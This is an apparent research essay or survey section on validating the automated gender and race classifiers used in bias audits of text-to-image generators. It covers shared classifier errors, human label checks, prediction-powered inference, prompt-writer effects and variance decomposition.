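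A single accuracy figure can't show whether a classifier's errors depend on the prompt or the generator. *ContextBias* (2026) reports a check of automated labels on 1,200 images, covering ten roles in three contexts from four generators. Three annotators agreed with one another 91.4% of the time, and their consensus matched the automated labels 82.6% of the time. The 82.6% figure is compatible with 90% agreement on two generators and 75% on the other two. With 300 images per generator, the same data could supply a separate figure for each.

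### Errors that parts of an audit share

Unrelated errors in different parts of an audit partly cancel, but shared errors can add up. Shared errors are plausible because many audits use closely related models for different tasks, though there is much less evidence of how large these errors are.

In the best-known case, *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation* (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023) used CLIP to label gender in images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 1.5, which also use CLIP's text encoder to process prompts. If CLIP associates "engineer" with men, the encoder could make the generator draw more men. The same association could also make CLIP label some images of women as men, so the audit would exaggerate the generator's actual bias.

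Seshadri and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the text encoder's contribution, and that CLIP brings its own biases to the labelling. They defend using CLIP by pointing out that its labels matched human labels in earlier work and that it was over 95% accurate across racial categories on the FairFace photographs. This is good evidence of overall accuracy, but it doesn't show how the error rate varies between occupations in generated images. In another step of the study, they chose a different text model to avoid "leaking biases" from Stable Diffusion's encoder.

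Their main question was whether Stable Diffusion exaggerates the gender skew in its training images. The problem affects this comparison less because CLIP labelled both sets of images, so an error that depends only on the occupation largely cancels. That error remains in an audit that reports only the gender shares in the generated images.

CLIP can also be accurate on generators that share its encoder. In the test of seven classifiers, CLIP correctly labelled 95.5% of the clear images from SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 and Dreamlike, which all use CLIP text encoders. But the test included no generator that works without CLIP, so it can't isolate the effect of sharing an encoder.

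The steering classifiers that Plitsis and colleagues used depend even more directly on the generator, because they take its activations as input. If the activations for "mechanic" resemble those for "man", a classifier may confuse the two.

Mucher and colleagues used Google's Gemini to label images from Google's Imagen and two competitors. If the two Google models learned from similar data, Gemini may label people in Imagen's images more accurately than people in the competitors' images. This is speculation, and the published check of 300 randomly sampled images is too small to test it. With about 100 images from each generator, a disagreement rate of 19% would have a margin of error of about eight percentage points. Labelling the same images with another company's model would be an easy first test.

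Classifiers can also inherit one another's errors. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) trained a gender classifier on labels from several vision-language models, including Qwen2.5-VL. *Beyond Content* (2025) assigned a gender to an image only if at least two of three such models agreed. If each of three models mislabels 10% of the images, the majority is wrong for 2.8% when their errors are independent and for 10% when they all mislabel the same images. All four models labelled nearly all of the faceless hairdressers as men, which shows that shared errors can be common. Both projects let the models decline to choose a gender, which should prevent many such errors.

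The prompt writer and the classifier can also share a stereotype. In the example of doctors and nurses, the errors nearly cancelled because the audit had the same number of images of each. If a language model wrote four doctor prompts for every nurse prompt, the measured share of women would be 27.6%, although the true share is still 30% for both occupations. A language model that describes nurses in pink scrubs would also add a cue that the classifier may respond to.

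The version of LLaVA that Marin-Llobet and colleagues tested uses Mistral-7B as its language model, and Plitsis and colleagues used Mistral-7B to write prompts. An auditor who combined the two would be writing prompts and classifying images with closely related language models, which could share stereotypes. But a stereotype in text doesn't always carry over to images. When Marin-Llobet and colleagues gave a model only the name of an occupation, the female association for nurses, florists and librarians grew stronger in its later layers, but it weakened in those layers when they used images.

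### When the direction of the error can be known

A similar problem arises in lending. Many US lenders must show that they don't discriminate by race but aren't allowed to ask applicants about it, so regulators have predicted race from surnames and addresses. These predictions appeared to exaggerate disparities, and *Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) explains why.

In the simplest example, a bank approves everyone from a rich neighbourhood and nobody from a poor one. The advantaged group makes up 70 of the 100 applicants in the rich neighbourhood and 30 of the 100 in the poor one. The true approval rates are 70% for the advantaged group and 30% for the other, a gap of 40 points. If a regulator assigns all applicants to the majority group of their neighbourhood, the estimated rates are 100% and 0%. The error is large because the neighbourhood determines both the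 predicted race and the outcome.

A uniform can have the same effect in an image audit. If 70% of the doctors are men and 70% of the nurses are women, a classifier that inferred gender only from uniforms would label every doctor as a man and every nurse as a woman. Real classifiers also use the face, so their errors are much smaller.

Chen and colleagues found that, in about 17 million mortgage applications, predicted labels overstated the gaps in approval between White applicants and Black or Hispanic ones. For Asian and Pacific Islander applicants, the labels could overstate or understate the gap. Raising the required certainty from 50% to 90% increased the share left unclassified from 6.5% to 63% and made the overstatement worse. Seshadri and colleagues also kept only images that CLIP classified with at least 90% certainty. If certainty is highest when the setting matches the apparent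 gender, this filter could exaggerate stereotypes too, but their results don't show whether it does.

Averaging the predicted probabilities avoids discarding anyone. On the mortgage data it understated the gaps, because White applicants had higher approval rates than their Black or Hispanic neighbours. The method also assumes the probabilities are right for the population under study. A classifier trained on photographs may have learned how often people in scrubs are women in those photographs, but a generator could draw people in scrubs as women more or less often.

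When the accuracies differ between two prompts, the direction of the error depends on how they differ:

- If the errors follow the stereotype, a measured gap that contradicts the stereotype is real and at least as large as it looks. A gap that confirms the stereotype could be too large, too small or spurious.
- If the errors run against the stereotype, as they might for hairdressers, a measured gap that confirms it is real and at least as large as it looks.

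Classifier errors that follow the stereotype can widen or narrow the measured gap, even when the error rates stay fixed. With the rates from the doctor and nurse example, if women make up 30% of the doctors and 70% of the nurses, the measured gap is 43.5 points instead of 40. If the true shares are 10% and 90%, the measured gap is 78.5 points instead of 80.

An auditor who doesn't know the direction of the prompt-dependent error can still limit its size. If the classifier's accuracy for each group differs by at most δ between two prompts, this error can add at most δ to the measured gap, so any measured gap larger than δ has the same sign as the true gap. In Gupta and Brown's audit of Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, DeepFace labelled 98% of pilots and 45% of social workers as men. To produce that gap through error alone, its accuracy for men or women would have to differ by at least 53 points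 between the two occupations. The gap between Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL would require a difference of only four points between the two models.

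## Checking the labels against human judgement

Auditors can find out whether a classifier errs more on one generator or prompt than on another only by having people label some of the images it classified. Some auditors collect such labels, but usually too few to answer that question. Others avoid human labelling by testing classifiers on images whose prompts already name the group.

### One reviewer and 50 images

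Gupta and Brown labelled 8,100 images with DeepFace, including 100 from OpenAI's GPT-image-1. One of them then reviewed a random sample of 50 and agreed with DeepFace on 48, or 96%. The 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 99%, so DeepFace could be mislabelling anywhere from about one image in 100 to one in seven.

We can infer almost nothing from this check about DeepFace's accuracy for women and men separately. At the overall male share of 76.4%, DeepFace would have labelled about 12 of the 50 people as women. Gupta and Brown don't report which way the two disagreements went. If both were women whom DeepFace took for men, it recognised 12 of 14 women (86%) and every man, and correcting the overall male share would lower it to 72%. If both were men whom it took for women, it recognised every woman and 95% of the men, and the corrected share would be 80%. Even if the direction were known,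 12 correct labels out of 14 would be compatible with any accuracy from about 60% to 96%.

The sample is also too small to include an image from each of the 80 combinations of occupation and Stable Diffusion version. The researchers ran DeepFace with a setting that makes it analyse the whole picture when it finds no face, so it returns a gender even then. They call the small sample and the single reviewer "genuine weaknesses".

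### How much error would overturn a finding

Their defence is that explaining away a male share of 76.4% would take "systematic, directionally consistent classifier error of an implausible magnitude". That magnitude is easy to calculate. Suppose the classifier never mistakes a man for a woman. If the measured share of men is m and the true share is t, the fraction of women it must label as men is

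(m − t) / (1 − t)

For a true share of 50%, this gives 0.264 / 0.5 = 53%, or more than half of the women.

An error rate like that is not implausible in itself for DeepFace. Doh, Gulati and colleagues (2026), in *Aesthetics as Structural Harm*, tested it on faces from Stable Diffusion. DeepFace labelled the gender of at least 98.5% of the men correctly, but only 64.0% of the women generated as "intelligent" and 18.5% of those generated as "unintelligent". Almost all of these errors would inflate a measured male share.

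The 50 reviewed images are the better defence of the headline result. If DeepFace had mislabelled 26.4% of all the images, the reviewer should have found about 13 disagreements. The chance of finding two or fewer would have been about one in 25,000, so the headline result stands.

Other findings in the same paper need much less error to overturn them:

| Finding | Alternative explanation | Women DeepFace would have to label as men |
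|---|---|---|
| 76.4% men overall | True share is 50% | 53% |
| 57.6% men in ten historically female occupations | True share is 50% | 15% |
| 57.6% men in the same occupations | True share is 19%, as in the workforce | 48% |
| In those occupations, 65.5% men for SDXL and 45.2% for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | No difference | 37% for SDXL, none for the newer model |

The second finding is fragile. Gupta and Brown call it more striking than the overall share, and their p-value for it is about 3 in 10²², but that accounts only for chance, not labelling errors. If DeepFace labelled 15% of the women as men, it would mislabel 7.6% of these images, and the hand check can't rule out an error rate that high. So it is uncertain whether most of the people in these images look like men. It is much more certain that they look like men far more often than people in the actual workforce do, since DeepFace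 would have to misread nearly half of the women for this to be wrong.

The small gaps between generators have no such protection. Gupta and Brown flag 16 of the 80 combinations as only indicative because they lie within 9.8 points of an even split, but that band accounts only for sampling error.

### Faces from prompts that name the group

In *Spatially Gated Demographic Steering for Debiasing Multi-Person Text-to-Image Generation*, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön used the race and gender given in each prompt as the correct labels. They used Flux and Stable Diffusion 3.5 to generate groups of two to four people who all had the same race and gender, with prompts such as "a group of three Black women". They kept an image only if a face detector found exactly the requested number of faces, which left 1,832 faces.

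| Classifier | Race accuracy | No usable race label | Gender accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | 95.7% | 2.5% | 99.7% |
| CLIP | 95.3% | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| DeepFace | 87.7% | 7.5% | 92.7% |

A test like this takes no annotator time and supplies plenty of faces from every group it includes, but it probably overstates the classifiers' accuracy. Including the word "women" in a prompt makes the generator more likely to draw people who clearly look like women. A prompt for "a plumber" doesn't specify a gender, so it will produce some people whose gender is hard to tell, and these are the people a classifier is most likely to mislabel. The face-count filter presumably removes some of the other difficult cases.

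The choice of races makes the test easier too. The prompts covered White, Black, Asian and Indian people. Nobody asked for a Latino or Middle Eastern person, so the test couldn't count it as an error if a classifier took one for White. (The "no usable label" column shows how often a classifier chose one of these missing groups.)

CLIP may also have benefited from sharing a text encoder with both generators. This can't have mattered much for gender, since FairFace did almost as well without sharing one.

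If the prompt asks for a woman but the generator draws a man, a classifier that correctly labels him a man is marked wrong. This must have been rare for gender, where accuracies were above 99%, but similar mismatches could account for some of the errors on race.

Results from such tests also vary with the faces requested. Wei and colleagues used 40,000 faces from eight generators, with prompts that also specified an age group, from young children to people over 60. FairFace's gender accuracy was 99%, and DeepFace's was 81%. If all of DeepFace's errors were women labelled as men, it would be mislabelling 38% of women, and a measured male share of 76.4% would correspond to a true share of 62%.

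Wei and colleagues then repeated the test for each of the six emotions their audit compares, with 4,000 faces per emotion. FairFace correctly labelled at least 97% of the faces of each gender in every case. Accuracy for each gender therefore varied by at most three points between emotions, so classifier error can't produce a large shift in gender balance between them. The same design would work for audits that compare occupations, with prompts such as "a female firefighter", although naming the gender would still make the faces easier to label.

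### When classifiers agree with each other

Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön also measured agreement among the three classifiers. Krippendorff's alpha, which uses the same scale as Cohen's kappa, was 0.94 for both race and gender. They regard this agreement as independent support because different developers built the three tools.

But the high alpha for gender was calculated partly from DeepFace's labels, and DeepFace was wrong about one face in 14. Tools from different developers can also share a weakness. *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020) cites research at the MIT Media Lab which found that gender classifiers from companies including Microsoft, IBM and Amazon were least accurate for dark-skinned women. If such classifiers mistake the same women for men, their labels for those women will agree perfectly despite being wrong.

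Disagreement between two classifiers is more informative than agreement because it sets a minimum for their error. If they give different labels to 8% of the images, at least one of them must be wrong on 4% or more. Comparing them can't set a maximum, because both may be wrong about the images they agree on.

It helps to choose models that have little in common. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* used models with different underlying language models and training data, because similar training could make them behave alike. The researchers also warn that labels from a single model can reflect spurious correlations. An auditor could send human annotators every image on which the models disagree, but would also need to send them a random sample of the rest.

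### Designing a human check

A check that can support corrections and comparisons needs more structure than a quick look at 50 images:

1. Decide whose perception the labels should represent, and recruit annotators accordingly.
2. Draw the images at random from the audit itself, within strata defined by prompt, generator and the classifier's label. Record what fraction of each stratum was drawn.
3. Show the images one at a time in random order, and hide the prompt, the generator and the classifier's label.
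4. Have at least three people label each image separately, with "unclear" as a permitted answer.
5. Report the share of unclear images, the agreement between annotators, and the classifier's accuracy for each group. Give these separately for each generator and each kind of prompt.
6. Treat prompts as clusters when calculating the margins of error.

The first step is to decide whose perception of gender the labels should match. *Algorithmic Gender Prediction Is Illegitimate, But Gender Imputation Can Yield Valid Measurements* (Dong and Wang, 2026) raises this question, "perceived by whom?", and suggests recruiters as annotators for an audit of how employers read names on job applications. For an image generator, the equivalent annotators would be the people who see its images, so one panel may not be enough for a product with users on several continents.

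Even a small study can use blind labelling. For *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* (2025), two annotators labelled every image in random order without seeing the prompt. They didn't know whether an image came from the original model or the debiased one, so any hopes they had for the new method couldn't influence their labels.

*Investigating Social Bias in Narrative Image Generation* (2026) shows especially clearly why agreement with human labels should be reported separately for each generator. Gemini 3.5 Flash, judging bias automatically, matched human annotations 92.7% of the time on images from open models but only 69.5% on those from proprietary ones. The researchers suspect that the open models' images were easier to judge because they were more often neutral. They used human labels for their main results.

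*DefaultShift* (2026), an audit of accelerated image generators, comes close to the design above, though it concerns the colours and backgrounds that generators choose by default. Fifteen annotators labelled 300 images from a reference generator and two accelerated versions. Each image received three judgements, and annotators could answer "unclear". For colour, 87% of the images had a clear label, and the classifier was right on 91.2% of those. Counting the unclear images as errors reduces its accuracy to 79.3%. Publishing both figures shows readers how much the measured accuracy depends on leaving out the unclear images.

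The researchers found no evidence that the classifier was worse on the accelerated versions. However, the interval for the difference in colour accuracy between the reference generator and one accelerated version runs from −4.6 to 12.0 points. These data are compatible with a drop of ten points, which could matter a great deal in a close comparison.

### How many images to label

The number of images to label by hand depends on what the labels are for. A few hundred are enough to correct the overall share of men to within two or three points. Ranking two similar generators takes more. The measured shares of men for Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL, for example, differed by only four points. If DeepFace mislabels about 5% of the images from each, checking 240 random images per generator would measure how far its errors shift that gap only to within about four points, which is as large as the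 gap itself. A margin of two points takes about 960 images per generator. If three annotators each spend five seconds on every image, that is four hours of work in total for each generator.

A corrected share is more precise if annotators sample images separately from each classifier label. Suppose a classifier is 95% accurate for both groups and a generator draws 20% women. Of the people labelled women, 17% are men, while only about 1% of those labelled men are women, so most of the mistakes are among the images labelled women, which is the smaller set. If annotators check 250 images from each set, the corrected share has a margin of error of about 1.5 percentage points, compared with 1.9 for 500 images drawn without regard to the label.

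Spreading the sample over many prompts matters at least as much. If a helmet hides the hair in most pictures of firefighters, the classifier will tend to be right or wrong about many of them together, and a second firefighter adds little new information. Let k be the number of labelled images per prompt and ρ the correlation between the errors on two images from the same prompt. The variance then grows by the factor

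1 + (k − 1)ρ

With ρ = 0.1, 500 images give about as much information as 147 independent images if they come from 20 prompts, and about as much as 455 if they come from 250 prompts with two images each.

An auditor rarely knows ρ, but can estimate the margin of error without it by repeatedly resampling whole prompts, rather than single images, and recalculating the result each time. With only 20 prompts, the estimate will be rough. Resampling whole prompts is appropriate when the audit's conclusion is meant to apply beyond the tested prompts, or when annotators labelled images from only some of them. If the conclusion is only about the tested prompts and the human labels cover them all, the prompts are strata and there is no such penalty.

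### Combining human and machine labels

The human labels can also improve the audit's estimate. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, describe a general method for combining a few trusted labels with many machine predictions. Count each label as 1 for a man and 0 for a woman. With N images labelled by the classifier and n of them also labelled by people,

estimated share = (1/N) Σ machine + (1/n) Σ (human − machine)

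The first term is the share an ordinary audit reports. The second is the classifier's average error in the sample that people checked.

Suppose a classifier labels 64% of 10,000 images as men, and annotators label a random 500 of the 10,000. The annotators judge 30 of the people the classifier labelled as men to be women, and 5 of those it labelled as women to be men.

1. The average difference is (5 − 30) / 500 = −0.05.
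2. The estimate is 0.64 − 0.05 = 0.59, or 59% men.
3. The variance of the differences is 35/500 − 0.05² = 0.0675.
4. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.0675/500 + 0.64 × 0.36/10,000) = 0.025.

The combined estimate is 59%, plus or minus 2.5 points. The 500 human labels alone would give a margin of 4.3 points, and reaching 2.5 without the classifier would take about 1,500 human labels. The classifier alone would give a margin of only 0.9 points, but its estimate of 64% would be wrong. Combining the two narrows the margin because the annotators and the classifier agree on 465 of the 500 images, so the differences between their labels vary much less than the labels themselves.

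Angelopoulos and colleagues trace this estimator to survey sampling, where statisticians call it the difference estimator. It works even if the classifier is inaccurate or errs at different rates on different prompts, as long as the checked images are a random sample of the audited ones. Correcting the share with the classifier's accuracy for each group, measured on the same 500 images, would also give 59%, but using accuracies measured on photographs might not.

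If the auditor sampled some strata more heavily, they have to weight each stratum's average difference by its share of all the images. If the annotators had checked 250 people with each label and found 23 women among the "men" and 7 men among the "women", the weighted correction would be −0.64 × 23/250 + 0.36 × 7/250, or −4.9 points. Without the weights, it would be −3.2 points.

The five-point correction applies to the whole set of images, where errors that vary by prompt can cancel out. Correcting the figure for each occupation requires human labels for that occupation.

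*PPI++* (2023) points out that when the classifier is poor, the original method's intervals can be wider than those from human labels alone. It corrects this by multiplying the machine labels by a weight λ in both terms. At λ = 0 the estimate uses only the human labels, and at λ = 1 it is the formula above. The data determine the best value in between. For the example it is about 0.83, which narrows the margin only from 2.5 points to 2.4.

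Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, use this to choose an automatic metric. When unlabelled items greatly outnumber labelled ones, the fraction of human labels that a metric saves is about the square of its correlation with human judgement. The classifier in the example has a correlation of 0.86, so it saves nearly three quarters of the labelling. A classifier with a correlation of 0.5 would save a quarter.

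Gao and colleagues mainly want to compare pairs of machine translation systems. On their six datasets, having people judge both systems' output for the same inputs was generally more efficient than using separate inputs. An auditor could likewise have people label images from two generators for the same prompts, then use those labels to correct the classifier's estimate of the difference in male share. The number of human labels this saves depends on how well the differences the classifier finds between the generators correlate with those people find. For two similar generators, that correlation could be much lower than 0.86.

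None of this works well with very few labels. For the review of 50 images, with both disagreements being women labelled as men, the formula gives 72% men with a margin of 5.5 points. If the reviewer had agreed with DeepFace on all 50, the differences would have had no variance and the margin would have been less than one point, although up to 6% of all the images could still have been mislabelled. Gao and colleagues propose a permutation test for small samples. It avoids the normal approximation but needs stronger assumptions about symmetry, and it can't correct for errors that don't appear in the sample.

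### Disagreement and bias among annotators

Prediction-powered inference uses human labels to correct for the classifier's bias, so its estimates carry the annotators' biases instead. A majority vote among annotators or classifiers can remove independent errors, but not errors that most of them share.

The limits of human labels are clearest for race. The 19 people who labelled faces for Wei and colleagues identified White, Black and Asian faces with 89% to 97% accuracy, but often confused Latino, Indian and Middle Eastern faces with one another. Wei and colleagues merged the groups that their raters confused, and attribute the confusion to the limits of judging by appearance. More annotators wouldn't solve that problem, which also affected the Hispanic label in the audit against US census figures. *Text-to-Image Representativity Fairness Evaluation Framework* (2024) found similar errors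 when it compared DeepFace's labels with human labels on 1,110 generated images. DeepFace often confused Middle Eastern, Latino and Asian people with each other or labelled them White.

Many generated images don't clearly show a person's race. The five evaluators in Masrourisaadat and colleagues' study were uncertain about race in 47% of Stable Diffusion's images, compared with 30% for gender. If they had been forced to choose, every image would have had a label, but some of those labels would have been guesses.

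Majority voting also discards disagreement that an auditor could use. The combined estimator accepts fractions as well as zeros and ones, so a face that one annotator sees as a man and two see as a woman can be given a value of 1/3 for "man". The estimate then describes how often a randomly chosen annotator would see a man.

Whether annotators should see the whole image or only the face depends on what the audit is meant to measure. Dong and Wang note that people read gender from clothing and hairstyle as well as from faces. Annotators who see the whole image may therefore label a figure in scrubs a woman partly because of the scrubs, as a classifier might. That label is right for an audit of what viewers see. An audit of whether the generator draws different faces for different jobs should show annotators only the face. Having separate panels label the full and cropped versions of a few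 hundred images would measure how much the rest of the image affects the labels.

Some researchers hope to replace the annotators with another model. *Inference Time Debiasing Concepts in Diffusion Models* uses GPT-4o as a third labeller and a chi-squared test to check whether its labels are statistically equivalent to the human ones. The test can miss a real difference, especially in a small sample, so a non-significant result doesn't establish equivalence. The paper also compares GPT-4o with each annotator, which is more useful because it can reveal errors that cancel out in the totals.

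People can also judge diversity without labelling anyone. To test their debiasing method, Thirugnana Sambandham and Schön showed 65 raters pairs of images, one made with the method and one without it, and asked which showed more diversity in race and gender. The raters chose the new method's image in 88% to 90% of judgements, depending on which alternative it was compared with, and agreement between raters was 0.73 by Krippendorff's alpha. This kind of test can confirm that people who know nothing about the classifier can see a large change, but it doesn't measure each group's share of the images, so the results can't be compared with a target distribution.

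## Checking the prompts and the pipeline as a whole

Human labels can correct the measured share of men, but only for the prompts in the audit. If a language model wrote most of those prompts about engineers, even perfect labels will give a figure that mostly describes pictures of engineers. The auditor still has to decide which prompts the figure should describe.

### Bias over which prompts?

*How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on grading language learners with language models, calls the choice of admissible prompts "a substantive decision, not a technical one". In an image audit, the right choice depends on what the auditor wants to know:

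- A company that wants to know whom its users see needs a random sample of its users' prompts.
- Someone comparing generators, or versions of one generator, needs a fixed list that stays the same each time.
- A developer who wants to know whether a debiased model can still fail needs a search for the worst cases, which doesn't show how common the failures are.

Outside auditors rarely have access to a company's logs, but they can use DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts from people who used Stable Diffusion through the chat platform Discord. *Descriptions of women are longer than that of men* (2024) warns that these people were early adopters, probably young and tech-savvy. The data include an anonymised user identifier, so an auditor can take the same number of prompts from each person to keep a few heavy users from dominating the sample. The auditor also has to remove prompts that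 state a gender. The result then applies only to prompts that leave gender open, so the auditor should report what fraction of all prompts do so.

Prompts can also come from captions of real images. *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (2023) used 4,614 such captions. The people in the original images had demographic labels, so the generated images could be compared with the originals. But captions describe existing pictures, and people may ask a generator for something quite different.

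*A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* uses the largest fixed list of prompts in these audits. Its 3,217 prompts cover occupations from US labour statistics, places, objects, and 1,405 activities that US crowd workers had recently done. A language model only tidied the grammar, for example by turning "call dad" into "a person is calling dad". When the researchers gave five activities to four language models, the resulting sentences were identical except for one missing "their". Five is a small sample, but the task leaves a model little room to add anything. An auditor who needs a language model only for fluent sentences can likewise restrict it to tidying grammar.

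### Testing the prompt writer

An auditor can measure the prompt writer's influence by keeping the generator, its settings and the classifier fixed and changing only who writes the prompts. In this design, which is still a proposal, several language models and a few people would write prompts from the same instructions, and each language model would then write a second set from different instructions. Plitsis and colleagues came closest when they ran curated prompts and prompts written by Mistral through the same generators, but the two sets also differed in occupations and template.

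Reweighting can separate the mix of occupations from the other differences. In this invented example, two language models write prompts for the same generator:

| Occupations | Writer A: prompts | Writer A: men | Writer B: prompts | Writer B: men | Common mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Technical | 60% | 85% | 30% | 80% | 40% |
| Care | 10% | 20% | 40% | 20% | 30% |
| Office | 30% | 60% | 30% | 60% | 30% |
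| All, as written | | 71% | | 50% | |
| All, reweighted | | 58% | | 56% | |

For writer A, the reweighted share is 0.4 × 85 + 0.3 × 20 + 0.3 × 60 = 58%. The gap between the writers falls from 21 points to 2, so nearly all of it came from the mix. The remaining 2 points could come from wording, or from different jobs within the technical group. Narrower groups would help tell these two causes apart.

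Reweighting makes the result less precise, because Writer A wrote few care prompts and each now counts three times as much. If the share of men varies equally within each group, 100 of A's prompts give about the same precision as 68 prompts written in the common mix. Reweighting also can't make up for an occupation that a writer never mentions.

Auditors need to test prompt wording separately. Girrbach and colleagues opened their prompts in five ways, including "a person", "an individual" and "someone", and made 40 images with each. Across five newer generators, "individual" leaned towards men and "person" towards women. The old Stable Diffusion model with the 32-point gap between near-synonyms leaned the same way, but the effects in this study were slight. Averaging results over several openings is an easy precaution.

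People should also read the prompts for text that reveals the attribute. Two readers can mark each prompt independently, without seeing the images, and use a separate category for doubtful cues such as a red dress. The auditor can then report the result with and without the doubtful prompts.

Whoever reads the prompts should look for the gender of everyone mentioned, not only the main person. One of the ten most male-dominated activity groups in Girrbach and colleagues' study is labelled "parent-son", so its prompts presumably mention a son. Their filter drops any image that shows both a man and a woman. If the classifier labels the boy male, the filter removes mothers with sons and keeps fathers with sons. The male skew in this group could therefore come largely from the filter.

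### Where the variation comes from

Most audits calculate a margin of error from the number of images, or at best from the variation between prompts. Neither margin accounts for how much the results would change with a different prompt writer or classifier.

Suppose an audit has W prompt writers, P prompts per writer, I images per prompt and C classifiers that all label the same images. Ignoring interactions, the variance of the measured share is

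σ²_writer / W + σ²_prompt / (W P) + σ²_image / (W P I) + σ²_classifier / C

Each σ² measures how much the share varies when only that component changes. For images, this means changing the random seed. Generating more images shrinks only the third term.

Mistral's prompts for Stable Diffusion 1.5 give a realistic starting point. The share of men was 69%, with a margin of six points for 1,000 images. That margin fits a standard deviation of about 28 points between prompts. Suppose that prompt writers also differ by a standard deviation of five points, and classifiers by three. The margins would then be:

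| Design | Images | Margin from image count | Margin from all four terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 writer, 100 prompts, 10 images each, 1 classifier | 1,000 | 2.9 points | 12.9 points |
| The same with 100 images per prompt | 10,000 | 0.9 points | 12.7 points |
| 4 writers, 25 prompts each, 10 images each, 2 classifiers | 1,000 | 2.9 points | 8.8 points |
| 4 writers, 100 prompts each, 10 images each, 2 classifiers | 4,000 | 1.4 points | 7.1 points |

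Using ten times as many images barely improves the estimate but makes it look far more certain. A confidence interval based only on the number of images would contain the average over all writers and classifiers about one time in three in the first design and about one time in nine in the second.

In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found the same pattern when language models judged other language models' answers. With one judge and one prompt wording, nominal 95% intervals had reasonable coverage at 100 comparisons, but at 2,000 they contained the target only 78% of the time. In two other applications, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% smaller than the corrected ones.

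The largest source of variation differs between pipelines. On a safety benchmark, Messing attributed 43.8% of the variance to the choice of judge and less than 0.5% to prompt wording. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test that needs no judge, differences between questions within subject categories made up 72.2% of the variance. *CyclicJudge* (2026) estimated that, for each of five language models, scores varied at least twice as much between judges as between repeated answers. None of these figures carries over to images, so Messing's advice to run a small pilot also applies to image audits.

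In a pilot for an image audit, three language models could write 20 prompts each, the generator could make ten images per prompt, and two classifiers could label all 600 images. One image per prompt wouldn't be enough, because the auditor couldn't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the seed. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026) makes the equivalent point about language-model benchmarks, where a design with single runs "cannot compute its own noise floor". Even this pilot would give only a rough estimate of the variation between the prompt-writing models, because with three models the true standard deviation could be anywhere from half to six times the estimate.

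An auditor comparing image generators needs to separate classifier errors that affect all the generators equally, and so cancel out, from those that can change the ranking. *Same Text, Different Numbers* (2026) separates these two types of error for seven language models that scored the same texts. About 33% of the variation in their scores came from some models giving higher scores overall, and another 32% came from models disagreeing about particular texts.

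An audit's results can also depend on the generator's settings, such as the guidance scale, which controls how strongly the prompt influences the image. *Efficient Fairness Auditing Across Guidance Scales in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026) cites evidence that group shares can change with this scale, and that debiasing at one value may not hold at another. Cohen and colleagues varied the scale for 45 prompts, keeping the seeds the same, and higher guidance gave more biased scores on three versions of Stable Diffusion.

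Girrbach and colleagues used the guidance scale each developer recommended, which ranged from 0 for Flux-Schnell to 7 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. This makes sense for measuring what users see by default, but it mixes differences between the models with differences in their settings. They also added "a high-quality picture of" to the prompts for the Stable Diffusion models but not to those for Flux. Repeating part of the audit with identical prompts would show whether the added phrase affected the comparison.

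### Images with a known answer

An auditor can test the pipeline on sets of images whose composition is already known:

1. Hand-label a pool of images from the audited generator for each prompt.
2. Draw a set that contains exactly 70% men and 30% women for every prompt.
3. Run the rest of the audit as if the generator had just produced these images.
4. Repeat with an even split.

If the classifier recognises 98% of men and 92% of women, the audit will report 71% men for the first set instead of 70%, and 53% for the second instead of 50%. It therefore overcounts men in both sets and shrinks the difference between them from 20 points to 18. Each prompt keeps its own images, so uniforms and backgrounds can mislead the classifier as they would in the real audit. A third set could contain 90% men among the engineers and 10% among the nurses, to check that the score detects stereotypes that cancel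 out in the total.

The evenly balanced set tests for false alarms, but the score's threshold must also allow for chance. With 100 prompts and 20 images per prompt, a generator that draws men and women equally often would exceed a mean absolute difference of 0.20 in about 5% of audits.

Published audits have tested parts of the pipeline this way. Teo and colleagues ran classifiers on photographs mixed in fixed proportions, and Lafargue and colleagues compared the results of their statistical tests with those from two hand-labelled image sets. One of their tests checked whether a group matched its target share. On the set of GAN faces, only two of the 15 groups matched their targets in the reference results, so the test could have wrongly reported a mismatch in only ten of its 75 cases. It did so in four of those ten.

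Neither study included a prompt-writing language model. Testing the whole pipeline would require replacing the generator with a stand-in that receives each prompt and returns hand-labelled images in preset proportions. This proposed test would need little beyond the labelled images and a short program.

### Swapping components

A finding about the generator should still hold when the prompt writer or classifier changes. Plitsis and colleagues published figures that include such a test for three generators. With the curated prompts, Stable Diffusion 2.1 had the highest share of men, followed by SDXL and Stable Diffusion 1.5. With Mistral's prompts, SDXL had the highest share and 2.1 the lowest. The differences with Mistral's prompts are within the margins of error, so they neither establish a new ranking nor support the one from the curated prompts.

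With CLIP, *MineTheGap*'s bias ranking had a correlation of 0.72 with US labour statistics. When Cohen and colleagues replaced CLIP with two versions of SigLIP, a similar model, the correlation fell to 0.63 and 0.62. Luccioni and colleagues' method reached 0.68 on the same data and *OpenBias* reached 0.64, so *MineTheGap* beats both only with CLIP. Cohen and colleagues chose CLIP because it did best on this test, and a fresh set of occupations would give a fairer comparison.

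Safety filters need the same checks as classifiers. In *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets*, 35% of the captions came from images of women, but these captions produced 52% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion's safety checker marked as unsafe. Pictures generated from them were flagged about twice as often as pictures from the other captions. The researchers could not determine whether the generator produced more sexual or otherwise unsafe images for these captions or the checker flagged images of women more readily. Having people judge the same images would help distinguish these explanations. An auditor who discards flagged images risks removing images of women more often than images of men.

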